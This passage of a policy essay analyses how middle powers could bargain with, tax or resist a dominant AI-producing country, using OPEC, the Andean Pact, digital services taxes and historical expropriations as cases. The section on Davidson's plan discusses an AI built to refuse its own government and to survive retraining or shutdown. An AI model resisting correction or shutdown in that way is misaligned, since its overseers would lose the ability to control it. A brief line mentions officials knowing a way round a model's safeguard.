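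| Countries that ban the service | Price elsewhere | Company's revenue | Revenue lost per ban | Buyers' gain in each open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 160 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 156 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 120 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | – | 0 | 16 | – |

When one country imposes a ban alone, the company loses 16 in revenue but earns most of it back by selling its spare capacity to the other nine. When nine countries impose bans together, the one remaining market can't absorb that capacity, and most of the chips stand idle. Each ban then costs the company more than three times as much as a ban by one country alone.

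Such a coalition is hard to sustain because every country that joins makes AI cheaper for those that don't. With the same numbers, once half the countries have banned the service, buyers in each open country gain 8 instead of 2, so a government that was indifferent at the start now has a good reason to stay out.

The leak happens only if chips are scarce. If the company had capacity to spare, it would already be selling as much as it wanted in every country, so each ban would cost it the full 25 it earned there. Capacity does seem scarce now. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that American AI companies face a "crunch" in the computing power they need to serve customers.

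Investment leaks in a similar way, as France learned in the 1960s when American manufacturers built in Belgium instead.

### OPEC and the Andean Pact

Two groups of developing countries tried to act together in the 1970s. OPEC, which five oil exporters had founded in 1960, coordinated oil sellers, while the Andean Pact did the same for countries that wanted foreign investment on better terms.

In February 1971 OPEC's members agreed to stop shipments by any company that refused to pay a minimum tax rate of 55%. The companies signed within a fortnight. A government making this threat alone would have risked losing its sales to its neighbours, as Iran had in the early 1950s. In 1971 the neighbours were making the same threat, and the companies had nowhere else to find so much oil.

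Keeping the price up later was harder, because each member could earn more by selling above its agreed share while the others held back. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that, between 1982 and 2009, OPEC's members produced more than their combined quota 96% of the time. At first Saudi Arabia made up for this by cutting its own output, from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 3 million in 1985. It then gave up and raised production, and the price collapsed.

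The United Arab Emirates' departure from OPEC suggests that a coalition can lose an important member and keep working, at least for a while. The Emirates left on 1 May 2026 after 59 years. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that by September the country was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its quota would have allowed, or about 14%, though its state oil company disputes the figures. The war with Iran was disrupting its neighbours' exports at the time, so the increase is a poor measure of what a member normally gains by leaving. American government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) put OPEC's loss at four percentage points of world production. Yet three months after the departure, the wider OPEC+ alliance could still act together, according to Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the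 UAE's Withdrawal* (2026).

In December 1970 the members of the Andean Pact (Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) adopted common rules for foreign investors, so that none of them could attract a factory by offering softer terms than its neighbours. A new foreign manufacturer that wanted to sell duty-free throughout the group had to transfer a majority of its shares to local owners within 15 years, or 20 in the two poorest countries. It could normally send home profits of no more than 14% of its investment each year.

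Chile's military government offered investors better terms in 1974 and left the pact in 1976. The remaining members, which by then included Venezuela, raised the limit on profits the same year, and in 1987 they let each country set its own ownership rules. The group had about 70 million people, fewer than Brazil alone, and a carmaker that disliked its rules could build in Brazil or Mexico. No member could make up for the others' defections the way Saudi Arabia did for a time in OPEC.

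Automated factories and data centres resemble the investments the Andean countries competed for, because their owners can put them in many places. Shared limits on foreign ownership would therefore need to cover most of the attractive sites. The machines, materials and memory needed for advanced chips are more like oil in 1971, since a few countries supply them and buyers have no good substitute. A coalition of these suppliers could be much smaller, though the Netherlands or Japan would have to forgo sales worth billions to sustain it.

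### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers, in Forethought's newsletter, relies on that kind of leverage. Its first aim is to keep them supplied with the leader's AI on the same terms that American companies get. If AI companies compete, that access alone might let middle powers keep a large share of the gains.

Davidson proposes that these countries build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in those companies once they go public, and support American foreign policy. They would back up the bargain by being ready to supply China instead. Davidson also wants them to adopt American AI widely, so that the sellers would lose more by cutting them off. This could backfire, because a country whose hospitals and factories run on American AI would also suffer from a cut-off, probably more than the seller.

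A leader with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might no longer need its allies' chips. In the second stage of Davidson's proposal, middle powers would therefore use their leverage beforehand to make sure that such a system refuses to help the United States attack other countries or override their sovereignty. This wouldn't limit how large the American share of world output could grow, but the United States would have given up the means to coerce other countries.

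Davidson sees serious difficulties with the second stage. A binding restriction would have to survive any American attempt to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, which amounts to permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Other governments would also have to verify that no group of Americans could ever undo the restriction, which is more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting software. Davidson expects a gradual transfer at best, and thinks middle powers should start pressing for it now because their leverage will shrink.

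A reader of the post asked whether middle powers would stay together or each make its own arrangement with the United States. The plan makes separate arrangements quite likely, since an AI company can offer a data-centre deal to one country at a time.

### A joint frontier project

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In response to the episode, Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) estimates that building an equally advanced AI of their own would cost other democracies about $500 billion over four years.

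| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, regions and industries that might turn against the project | $80 billion |
| Staff, mostly from American AI companies | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies in the member countries | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
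| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that the chip figures could be well off but thinks the order of magnitude is right. The total would cost the EU, Canada and Australia, the most likely first members, about half a percent of their combined GDP each year. It is less than the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026 alone.

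Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring talent and chip technology, but Leicht doubts that they would risk their relations with the United States. He expects the United States to target individual members with offers and pressure, so he would make every government pay most of its contribution up front, with no right to withdraw it. The project would depend on American chips. If the United States blocked their sale, the members would withhold chip-making machines and materials, which would also hurt Nvidia and give it a reason to lobby for the members.

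In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht estimated that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, because chips would be scarcer and the American companies further ahead. He doesn't expect the project to happen, and can't think of a treasury that would pay its share.

Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of a company that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that second-best AI won't protect anyone if the United States cuts off its best models, and that importing is cheaper if it doesn't. This is a reasonable argument about security, but it matters less to a government that wants to limit the leader's income. Leicht points out that an open model four months behind would undercut American companies soon after each release, which is what such a government would want. But Chinese developers already provide much of this competition for free, so a European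 version would add little unless the Chinese models became unavailable.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes forming the same coalition but using it first to bargain for access. The Netherlands, acting alone, got little out of ASML because the United States could press it over security, finance and trade. Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy and German industrial data might together give a coalition more bargaining power. The United States could still split off the members one by one, as it could with Leicht's project, but trying to bargain would cost far less than $500 billion. If the coalition held together, it could go on to build a frontier model.

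Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, since this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit part of their public purchasing to one another's industrial AI, in fields such as power grids, hospitals and railways. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If they reserved 1% of that for AI from coalition members, they would spend €20 billion a year on it, twice the public money offered in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres. Such a commitment works like a partial import barrier, because some of the sales would otherwise have gone to American or Chinese companies. International procurement rules restrict this kind of preference but make exceptions for security.

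Europe's record suggests that the form of the agreement matters a great deal. The Airbus project had its own capital, a company responsible for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had an association that wrote standards, and it never produced a rival to the American providers.

### Staying close to the leader

Leicht prefers integration with the United States. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Germany would supply the automated factories and their data, and America would supply the models. If good factories are as scarce as good AI, the factories' owners could keep much of the profit.

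Leicht proposed that countries secure access by offering American AI companies large data centres within about two years, in return for a written promise of the same models at the same time as American customers. The companies would then have a reason to lobby against any restriction that made them break the promise. No country had such a guarantee when he gave the interview. The government order behind the June shutdown applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell users apart. Leicht did not think the shutdown counted against his proposal, since Americans were also affected, but a company with better identity checks could have cut off only foreign users.

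*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the general strategy of allying with a superpower and hoping that it will respect one's sovereignty. The paper proposes instead that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. This would prevent the threat of domination from arising, but the coalition would have to restrain the same countries that Leicht's coalition could barely hope to resist.

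A country can stay close to the leader and still use some defences. Leicht would "definitely" screen foreign purchases of manufacturers, because owners who don't yet see how valuable a factory could become in an AI economy may sell it too cheaply. But joining the leader's arrangements may make it harder to join others. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter in August 2026 which, according to Brookings, says that signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers.

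Leicht would switch to the joint project if the United States blocked deals for access or stopped selling chips even for allied data centres, and if governments were willing to pay for it. By then the project would cost more, and the chips it needed might already be unavailable.

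## Predicting economic reprisals

If Germany banned AI imports or seized an American factory, the American government would have many ways to retaliate without force. It could tax German cars, freeze German assets in New York, back its companies' lawsuits, or stop Germany from buying chips and AI models. The likely cost of such reprisals is part of P in the seizure inequality. A tax or an import ban is also worthwhile only if its benefits exceed this cost.

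### Power from the threat to stop trading

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade gives one country power over another. Both countries gain from trade, so each can hurt the other by stopping it, and the one that would suffer less has the power. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only about 1.5% of Germany's imports. Germany could have bought tobacco elsewhere, while Bulgaria would have struggled to find other buyers.

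Germany built up this position by paying Bulgaria and its neighbours more than the world price for their farm exports. This drew their farmers away from other markets and gave them a reason to want good relations with Berlin. The German government hardly needed to threaten anyone, because Bulgarian ministers could work out for themselves what their country would lose in a quarrel.

*The Future of American Economic Power* (Harrell, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States has more leverage over Mexico, which sends 80% of its goods exports to the United States, than over India, which sends less than 20%. Harrell adds that the leader can lose power while keeping a large share of a market. Once an alternative supplier is big enough to rely on, other countries can refuse the leader's demands, even if most of them still buy from the leader.

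### How large a threat the leader can make

A rough measure of what a leader can obtain by threatening a cut-off is

Credible threat = T − L

T is what the target would lose from the cut-off and L is what the leader would lose. The target would rather be cut off than give up more than T in concessions. The larger L is, the more likely the target is to think the leader is bluffing.

In the earlier example of a single AI seller, an untaxed market is worth 12.5 to the buying country and 25 to the seller. The seller has more to lose, so its threat to leave isn't very credible. After a 56% tax on revenue, the market is worth 26.4 to the country and 11.1 to the seller. The tax has made the threat credible by raising T − L from −12.5 to 15.3.

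If the seller left to deter other governments from copying the tax, it would lose 11.1, and it would save 13.9 for each government it deterred. Governments have reputations too. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining in which a strong public norm against giving in can partly replace secure supplies. A government whose voters would punish it for yielding is a less attractive target.

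L probably shrinks as the leader grows. A leader that mainly sells robots to its own robot factories loses little when a foreign customer disappears. If chips are scarce, it can also sell the freed capacity to someone else, as in the example of ten countries sharing a fixed supply.

T depends mostly on whether the target can replace what it loses. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) finds that a dominant country's power rises much faster as it approaches full control of an input's supply. The earlier formula for the cost of closing a market shows this effect when applied to AI alone, with a trade elasticity (θ) of 2. When the leader's share of a country's AI spending rises from 40% to 50%, the loss from a cut-off rises from 23% to 29% of what the AI budget buys. When the share rises from 85% to 95%, the loss rises from 61% to 78%. A laggard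 that gets even a tenth of its AI from other suppliers is therefore much safer than one that relies entirely on the leader.

The danger is that every laggard does far more than this. In the basic version of the model, the dominant country runs a payment system that becomes more useful as more countries join. Each government fears pressure, so it moves its banks to a domestic system and ignores the harm to the countries that remain. Every country ends up using its own small system, and all are worse off than they would be with no coercion and no defences. AI services could work the same way if models improve with wide use.

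The dominant country also loses from this, so it can gain by limiting its own freedom to coerce. Leicht wants American AI companies to guarantee equal access in writing, which would be a commitment of this kind, although a company can't bind its government.

Threats may have much of their effect before a leader carries them out. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) cites a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases between 1945 and 2005, of which 567, or 40%, never went beyond a threat. In some of those cases the target gave in and in others the threat was a bluff, so the count doesn't measure how often threats work.

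### Cutting off aid after a seizure

The United States once tried to make its response to expropriation automatic. Under the Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962, the president had to suspend aid to any government that seized American property and took no appropriate steps towards compensation within six months. The standard of compensation was close to the one Hull had demanded from Mexico.

US presidents formally invoked the Hickenlooper Amendment only twice, against Ceylon in 1963 and Ethiopia in 1979. Ceylon had taken facilities belonging to American oil distributors. It settled with them in 1965, but only after an election had brought in a new government.

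In 1968 Peru's military government seized the International Petroleum Company, a subsidiary of what is now Exxon. The Hickenlooper Amendment required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property without compensation, but Nixon put off applying it because Peru might have responded by seizing other American companies or turning to the Soviet Union. American officials instead quietly held back loans to Peru, and they did the same to Chile after it nationalized its copper mines in 1971. Peru settled most of the American claims in 1974. By then Congress had given the president the power to waive the amendment.

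The law was meant to make the threat credible by removing the president's choice. But using it could still lose the United States a friendly government, so presidents avoided it. Informal pressure was easier to adjust and deny. A laggard that looked only at formal sanctions would therefore underestimate the risk of seizing American property.

### What arbitration collects

Since the 1960s, governments have signed thousands of treaties that let a foreign investor bring a claim against a host state before an international panel. If the panel awards damages and the state doesn't pay, the investor can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's commercial property there.

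Venezuela tested this system in 2007, when President Hugo Chávez demanded majority control of the heavy-oil projects in the Orinoco Belt. Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil accepted minority stakes. ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil refused, lost their projects and went to arbitration.

| Company | Claimed from the state | Awarded | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConocoPhillips | About $30 billion | $8.7 billion from the state (2019); $2.0 billion from the state oil company (2018) | About $0.8 billion by the end of 2024 |
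| ExxonMobil | About $15 billion | $1.6 billion from the state (2014), mostly annulled in 2017; $77 million after a rehearing (2023); $0.9 billion from the state oil company (2012) | Most of the $0.9 billion, largely through frozen accounts and cancelled debts |

ConocoPhillips had collected less than a tenth of its awards 17 years after losing the oil. A president who looks only five years ahead would give such a penalty little weight.

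Most of what the companies collected came from Venezuelan property abroad. ExxonMobil had frozen about $300 million in New York before its first award. In 2018 ConocoPhillips won court orders against the Caribbean terminals of Venezuela's state oil company, and within months the state company agreed to pay. It stopped paying the following year, as American sanctions and falling production cut its income. Those sanctions also protected Venezuela's largest foreign asset, the American refiner Citgo, because creditors needed the US Treasury's permission to take it over.

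Iran's creditors did much better. The United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage. The 1981 settlement put part of the money into an account to pay the awards of a tribunal in The Hague, and required Iran to refill the account when it ran low. American claimants, including oil companies, collected more than $2 billion.

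A laggard with few assets abroad can therefore put off paying for decades. But a laggard that has bought a large stake in the leader's companies, as Trammell recommends, holds assets the leader can freeze. American officials have become more willing to use this power. Harrell reports that US sanctions lists grew from 912 names in 2000 to more than 17,000 at the end of 2025.

### The dispute over digital services taxes

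The best recent evidence of how the United States responds to taxes, as opposed to seizures, is its campaign against digital services taxes. The campaign began in July 2019, when France adopted its tax and the United States opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American commerce. The United States announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, such as cosmetics and handbags, but suspended the tariff before it took effect.

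In June 2021 the Biden administration announced 25% tariffs against six more countries and suspended them the same day, according to Saving Seafood (2021), a fishing-industry site. That October, five European governments agreed to drop their taxes once a global deal on taxing large multinationals took effect. That deal never took effect, and the Tax Foundation notes that the truce has lapsed.

President Trump has since made much larger threats. In August 2025 he threatened countries that kept digital services taxes with tariffs and limits on their purchases of American chips (EconoFact, *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*). On 26 June 2026 he promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that went ahead with such a tax, whatever trade deals it had signed (text in Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026).

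| Country | American pressure | What happened to the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Broke off trade talks and threatened tariffs, June 2025 | Withdrawn two days later |
| India | 25% tariffs announced and suspended, 2021 | 2% levy ended in 2024, advertising tax in 2025 |
| Malaysia | Talks over general tariffs, 2025 | Promised not to tax American social media platforms |
| Turkey | 25% tariffs announced and suspended, 2021 | Cut from 7.5% to 5% in 2026, and to 2.5% from 2027 |
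| France | 25% tariff announced and suspended; 100% on wine threatened, June 2026 | Kept at 3%; raised $875 million in 2025 |
| Britain | 25% tariffs announced and suspended, 2021 | Kept at 2%; raised $1.25 billion |
| Italy | The same | Kept at 3% and extended to smaller firms; raised $720 million |
| Spain | The same | Kept at 3%; raised $463 million |
| Austria | The same | Kept at 5%; raised $155 million |

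CCIA, an American technology lobby that wants the taxes abolished, calculates in *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) that these five European governments collected $3.6 billion from them in 2025, up from $3.0 billion in 2024.

Hirschman's reasoning explains Canada's decision well, since Canada sends more than 70% of its exports to the United States. It explains India's less well, because India depends much less on the American market but gave up its taxes anyway. Bloomberg Government's *It’s Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), an opinion piece, attributes both decisions to American pressure, but India ended the 2% levy in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The EU sets tariffs as a bloc, so its members can hope for a joint response when the United States singles one of them out, but Britain kept its tax despite being outside the EU.

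France's refusal may also have made financial sense. French producers sell Americans roughly $2.5 billion of wine a year. A 100% tariff would cancel the gain from the tax only if France lost about 35 cents for every dollar of those sales. Producers would sell some of the wine elsewhere, and American drinkers would pay part of the tariff.

American law also slows the president down. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration turned to Section 301, which requires an investigation and public comment. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) describes an unusually quick case, over forced labour, in which imposing tariffs still took more than four months. The government can sometimes revive tariffs from suspended or closed cases, so it might move faster against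 Spain or Italy, which have already faced such cases, than against a country with a new tax.

Covington's list of Section 301 tariffs in force in August 2026 includes none aimed specifically at a digital services tax. The closest is a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods, imposed partly because of Brazil's digital trade rules. In November, USTR (2026) announced new findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity. So for seven years the United States mostly threatened tariffs over digital services taxes rather than imposing them, and the threats swayed some governments but not the five that collect the most from these taxes.

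This record may be a poor guide to an AI tax large enough to limit the leader's income. In Wossnig's simulation, AI fees come to about 13% of the host country's output, so a 30% tax on them would raise nearly 4% of output a year. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate that ending all trade with the United States would cost Germany 1.9% of its economic activity in the short run. If Germany paid AI fees on the scale Wossnig simulates, losing all of today's trade with the United States might cost it less than the tax raised. Losing the AI would cost much more, because a country that pays 13% of its output for a service presumably gets more than that from it.

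### Withdrawing chips and models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Trump's threat of August 2025 shows that an American president is willing to link chips to a tax dispute. A laggard that lost its supply would feel the loss slowly, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working for years. It would have time to negotiate or find another supplier, but it would fall further behind each year.

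Cutting off access to a model takes effect at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led the company to shut them off for everyone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed officials knew of a way around a safeguard against finding software vulnerabilities, but disagreed that this justified a recall. Access returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

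The order made no demand of any foreign government, so it wasn't a reprisal. But it showed foreign customers how quickly they could lose a service, and Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that it made Europe more eager to have its own AI. This fits Clayton and colleagues' model, which predicts that customers will start to build alternatives when they see that a supplier can be shut off, and that the supplier's country will lose some of its power as a result.

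China is preparing similar powers. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that a draft published on 16 October would control exports of 23 AI technologies. It would cover installing restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through a website or an app, and it would exempt technology that is already public. A German bank could therefore keep a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but might need Beijing's approval for a later one. This makes China a less reliable second supplier, because a laggard that turned to it after an American cut-off could then face Chinese demands. China used similar leverage in spring 2025, when it cut off exports of rare earth metals, which many industries need, during its tariff dispute with the United States.

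A leader can also pressure companies instead of governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that a company considers only its own costs. Suppose the United States told a German cloud company to stop using a German AI supplier or lose its American chips. The company would probably comply, since it has no reason to consider Germany's gain from having its own supplier. The German government might have refused the same demand.

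American AI companies could also withdraw by their own choice. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that they could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxation. Technology companies have so far withdrawn only products that earned them little. Google closed its news service in Spain from 2014 to 2022 over payments to publishers, and Meta has blocked news on Facebook in Canada since 2023 for a similar reason. In 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, where it earned billions, but it stayed and signed deals with publishers.

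When governments introduced digital taxes, Google added a surcharge to advertisers' bills in several countries and kept selling there. According to EconoFact, it is unsettled how much of these taxes the companies bear. If local customers pay most of the tax, a company has little reason to leave, but the laggard is mainly taxing its own economy.

### Ordinary choices or coercion

The baseline set at the start is the continuation of existing trade, investment and services. Against that baseline, whether a reprisal counts as coercion can depend on whether it comes with a demand.

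| Measure | Result on the baseline test |
|---|---|
| Tariff that ends if the laggard repeals its tax | Coercion |
| Aid cut-off that ends if the laggard pays compensation | Coercion, if the laggard had good reason to expect the aid |
| Arbitration award equal to the value of what the laggard took | Not coercion: the laggard is about as well off as if the investment had continued |
| Freezing reserves until the laggard returns a factory | Coercion |
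| Controls on chips or models with no demand attached, such as the June 2026 order and China's draft | Not coercion, though buyers are worse off |
| Refusing to supply chips until the laggard repeals its tax | Coercion |
| Company leaving because a tax has made the market unprofitable | Ordinary trade |
| Company threatening to leave unless the laggard repeals the tax | A threat by the company, and by the leader only if its government is behind it |

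Many governments would deny that most of these reprisals are coercive. They regard trade and aid as theirs to give or withhold, and international law partly supports them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because no state has a general duty to go on trading. But it also found that the embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. Similarly, a government that has promised low tariffs in a trade agreement can't defend a 100% tariff simply by saying it is free to set its own tariffs.

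The EU takes a view much closer to the baseline test. A 2023 regulation defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision that is theirs to make. It allows the EU to respond with its own tariffs and restrictions. President Macron argued along these lines when Trump threatened tariffs on French wine over a French tax. He said the tax was part of French law and it was "not up to the United States" to decide what that law should be (Xinhua's *France not to give in to U.S. tariff threats on French wines* (2026)).

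American officials answer that France acted first, with a tax whose thresholds spare nearly all French companies. The complaint may be fair, but France demanded nothing of the US government when it imposed the tax, whereas the US used the tariff threat to demand something of France. This disagreement makes reprisals harder to predict from gains and losses alone, because a leader that considers tariffs an ordinary right will use them over small sums, and a laggard that considers them coercion may refuse to yield even when yielding would lose it less.

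## Judging whether the leader would turn to force

All the reprisals discussed so far stop short of armed force. Nineteenth-century Britain gives some idea of when a trading power uses it. Britain was well ahead of other countries in industry and generally preferred to sell to them rather than rule them.

### Trade with informal control

Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, sum up British policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". They argue, against the common view, that Britain didn't lose interest in empire when its belief in free trade was strongest. Between 1841 and 1851 it occupied or annexed New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab, Hong Kong and several other places. Yet of the £1,187 million in credit that Britons had built up abroad by 1880, no more than a sixth was in territories that Britain ruled.

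In their account, Britain used its power when a government failed to provide acceptable conditions for trade and was also too weak to resist. Argentina and Brazil eventually needed little coercion because, once their economies depended on exports, the people who profited from the trade defended it in local politics. The United States and Russia were too strong to coerce. American manufacturers won tariffs against British goods. Russia refused free trade, so Britain encouraged grain farming in the Ottoman Empire, whose government it could push into lower tariffs.

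Egypt shows how a limited intervention can grow. Foreign loans had wrecked the country's finances, and British and French control of its budget provoked a revolt. Britain invaded in 1882, partly to protect bondholders and secure the Suez Canal before France could. The British government meant to restore a friendly ruler and leave. But the invasion had destroyed so much of the Egyptian state's authority that British troops stayed for decades.

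The historian D. C. M. Platt objected in 1968 that mid-Victorian governments had no such plan, and that they wanted equal treatment for British merchants and otherwise avoided getting involved. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can count a peaceful trading partner as a case of informal control and an invaded one as a case of necessity. Even so, *Informal Empire*, a recent history of the term, quotes the historian John Darwin's judgement that most serious work on empire still starts from Gallagher and Robinson. The theory's two conditions are the useful part for predicting an AI leader's behaviour, because an analyst can check in advance whether a laggard is blocking something valuable and whether it can resist.

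### Cases with and without force

The cases below include both outcomes. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often force follows a defence.

| Case | Defence | Reply | Other considerations | Ownership afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1839–60 | Opium ban, seizure of stocks, tight limits on foreign trade | Two wars | British India's opium revenue; diplomatic status | Britain took Hong Kong; China lost control of its tariffs |
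| Mexico, 1938 | Nationalization of foreign oil | Boycott and diplomatic pressure | American fear of German influence | Mexico kept the oil and paid compensation |
| Iran, 1951–53 | Nationalization of British-owned oil | Boycott, then a coup | Fear of communism | Iran kept legal title; foreign companies ran the industry |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | Seizure of unused American-owned land | Coup | Fear of communism | The company recovered its land |
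| Egypt, 1956 | Nationalization of the Suez Canal Company | Invasion | Arab nationalism; the war in Algeria; Israel's security | Egypt kept the canal and paid shareholders |
| Oil exporters, 1970s | Nationalization | Mostly negotiation | Need for oil; Soviet influence; the Vietnam War | Host governments kept the oil |

China defended itself in 1839 with an import ban and expropriation. The official Lin Zexu forced foreign merchants, most of them British, to hand over more than 20,000 chests of opium, and destroyed them. After losing the First Opium War to Britain, China had to pay 21 million silver dollars and open five ports. Further agreements held most of its import duties to about 5%, and it didn't regain control of its tariffs until around 1930. But Britain gained less than its merchants had hoped. Gallagher and Robinson note that the wars produced few new customers, because the Chinese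 economy remained largely self-sufficient.

Opposition at home didn't stop the second war. In 1857 Richard Cobden, Britain's best-known free trader, won a vote in Parliament condemning the attack on Canton. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election, won it comfortably and continued the war.

In 1951 Britain considered seizing the oil refinery at Abadan in Iran but gave up the idea, largely because the United States opposed it. Two years later American and British intelligence helped Iranian officers overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The British company had owned the whole industry before nationalization, but after the coup it held only 40% of the consortium that took over in 1954. American companies, which had owned nothing in Iran, held another 40%.

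Guatemala took nearly 400,000 acres of unused land from the United Fruit Company. The government offered about $600,000 for the first large part of it, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded almost $16 million. The CIA organised a coup in 1954, and many historians think communist influence on the Guatemalan government was a stronger motive than protecting the company. Shortly after the coup, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade.

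Bucheli and Decker write in *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances* that Mexico's 1938 nationalisation was the largest outside the communist world at the time. They argue that a government needs domestic allies to expropriate foreigners, and in Mexico those allies were organised workers. Such support probably makes a coup harder to arrange. President Roosevelt also had a strategic reason for restraint, since a hostile Mexico might have turned to Germany. Rivalry between great powers therefore discouraged a coup in Mexico, although it encouraged one in Guatemala.

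Chile's government, which nationalized the large American-owned copper mines in 1971, had workers' support, but the army overthrew it in 1973. The CIA had spent about $8 million opposing President Salvador Allende, though a US Senate committee found no evidence that the United States took a direct part in the coup itself. The new military government paid the American companies but kept the mines.

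Britain and France won most of the fighting at Suez but failed to regain the canal. The Egyptians sank ships in it, which closed it for about five months. Investors sold pounds, and the United States refused to help Britain support its currency until Britain agreed to withdraw. A leader that produced most of the world's output would face no larger economy that could put such financial pressure on it, but an attack could still wreck what it was trying to capture.

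### How well force protected investors

Of the hundreds of expropriations in developing countries between 1960 and 1985, only a few, such as Cuba's and Chile's, were followed by an invasion or coup that the United States had encouraged. The United States more often used economic pressure. In *The Empire Trap* (2013), the economic historian Noel Maurer traces American protection of foreign investments from the 1890s onwards. He finds that investors repeatedly drew reluctant presidents into their disputes, and that sanctions or covert action nearly always obtained compensation at market value or better. In separate work on Mexico, he calculates that the oil companies received more than their property was worth, though far less than they had demanded.

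Maurer's finding may be compatible with the low settlements of the 1970s, despite the apparent conflict. Taxes had already taken most of the profit from Middle Eastern oil by then, so the companies' remaining rights had a low market value. Maurer argues that international arbitration finally gave presidents an excuse to stay out of these disputes, and warns that they might be drawn back in if arbitration breaks down.

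Investors who knew about planned coups expected to profit from them. Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu studied companies that had lost property in countries where the CIA planned to overthrow the government, including Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. They compared each company's share price with the market around the dates when American officials approved the plans. The shares of a fully nationalized company rose by about 9% more than expected within four days, and by about 13% within 16. The approvals were top secret, so someone must have leaked or traded on the information.

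The price rises show that investors expected a coup to return property to its former owners, but not that officials approved coups to achieve this. The study also includes only countries where the CIA did plan a coup. A government that expropriates foreign companies should still assume that the former owners have a financial interest in its fall.

### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces struck targets across Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026) reports few American casualties. In the months before, the United States had attacked boats that it said were carrying drugs, seized tankers carrying sanctioned oil and destroyed a port facility with a drone.

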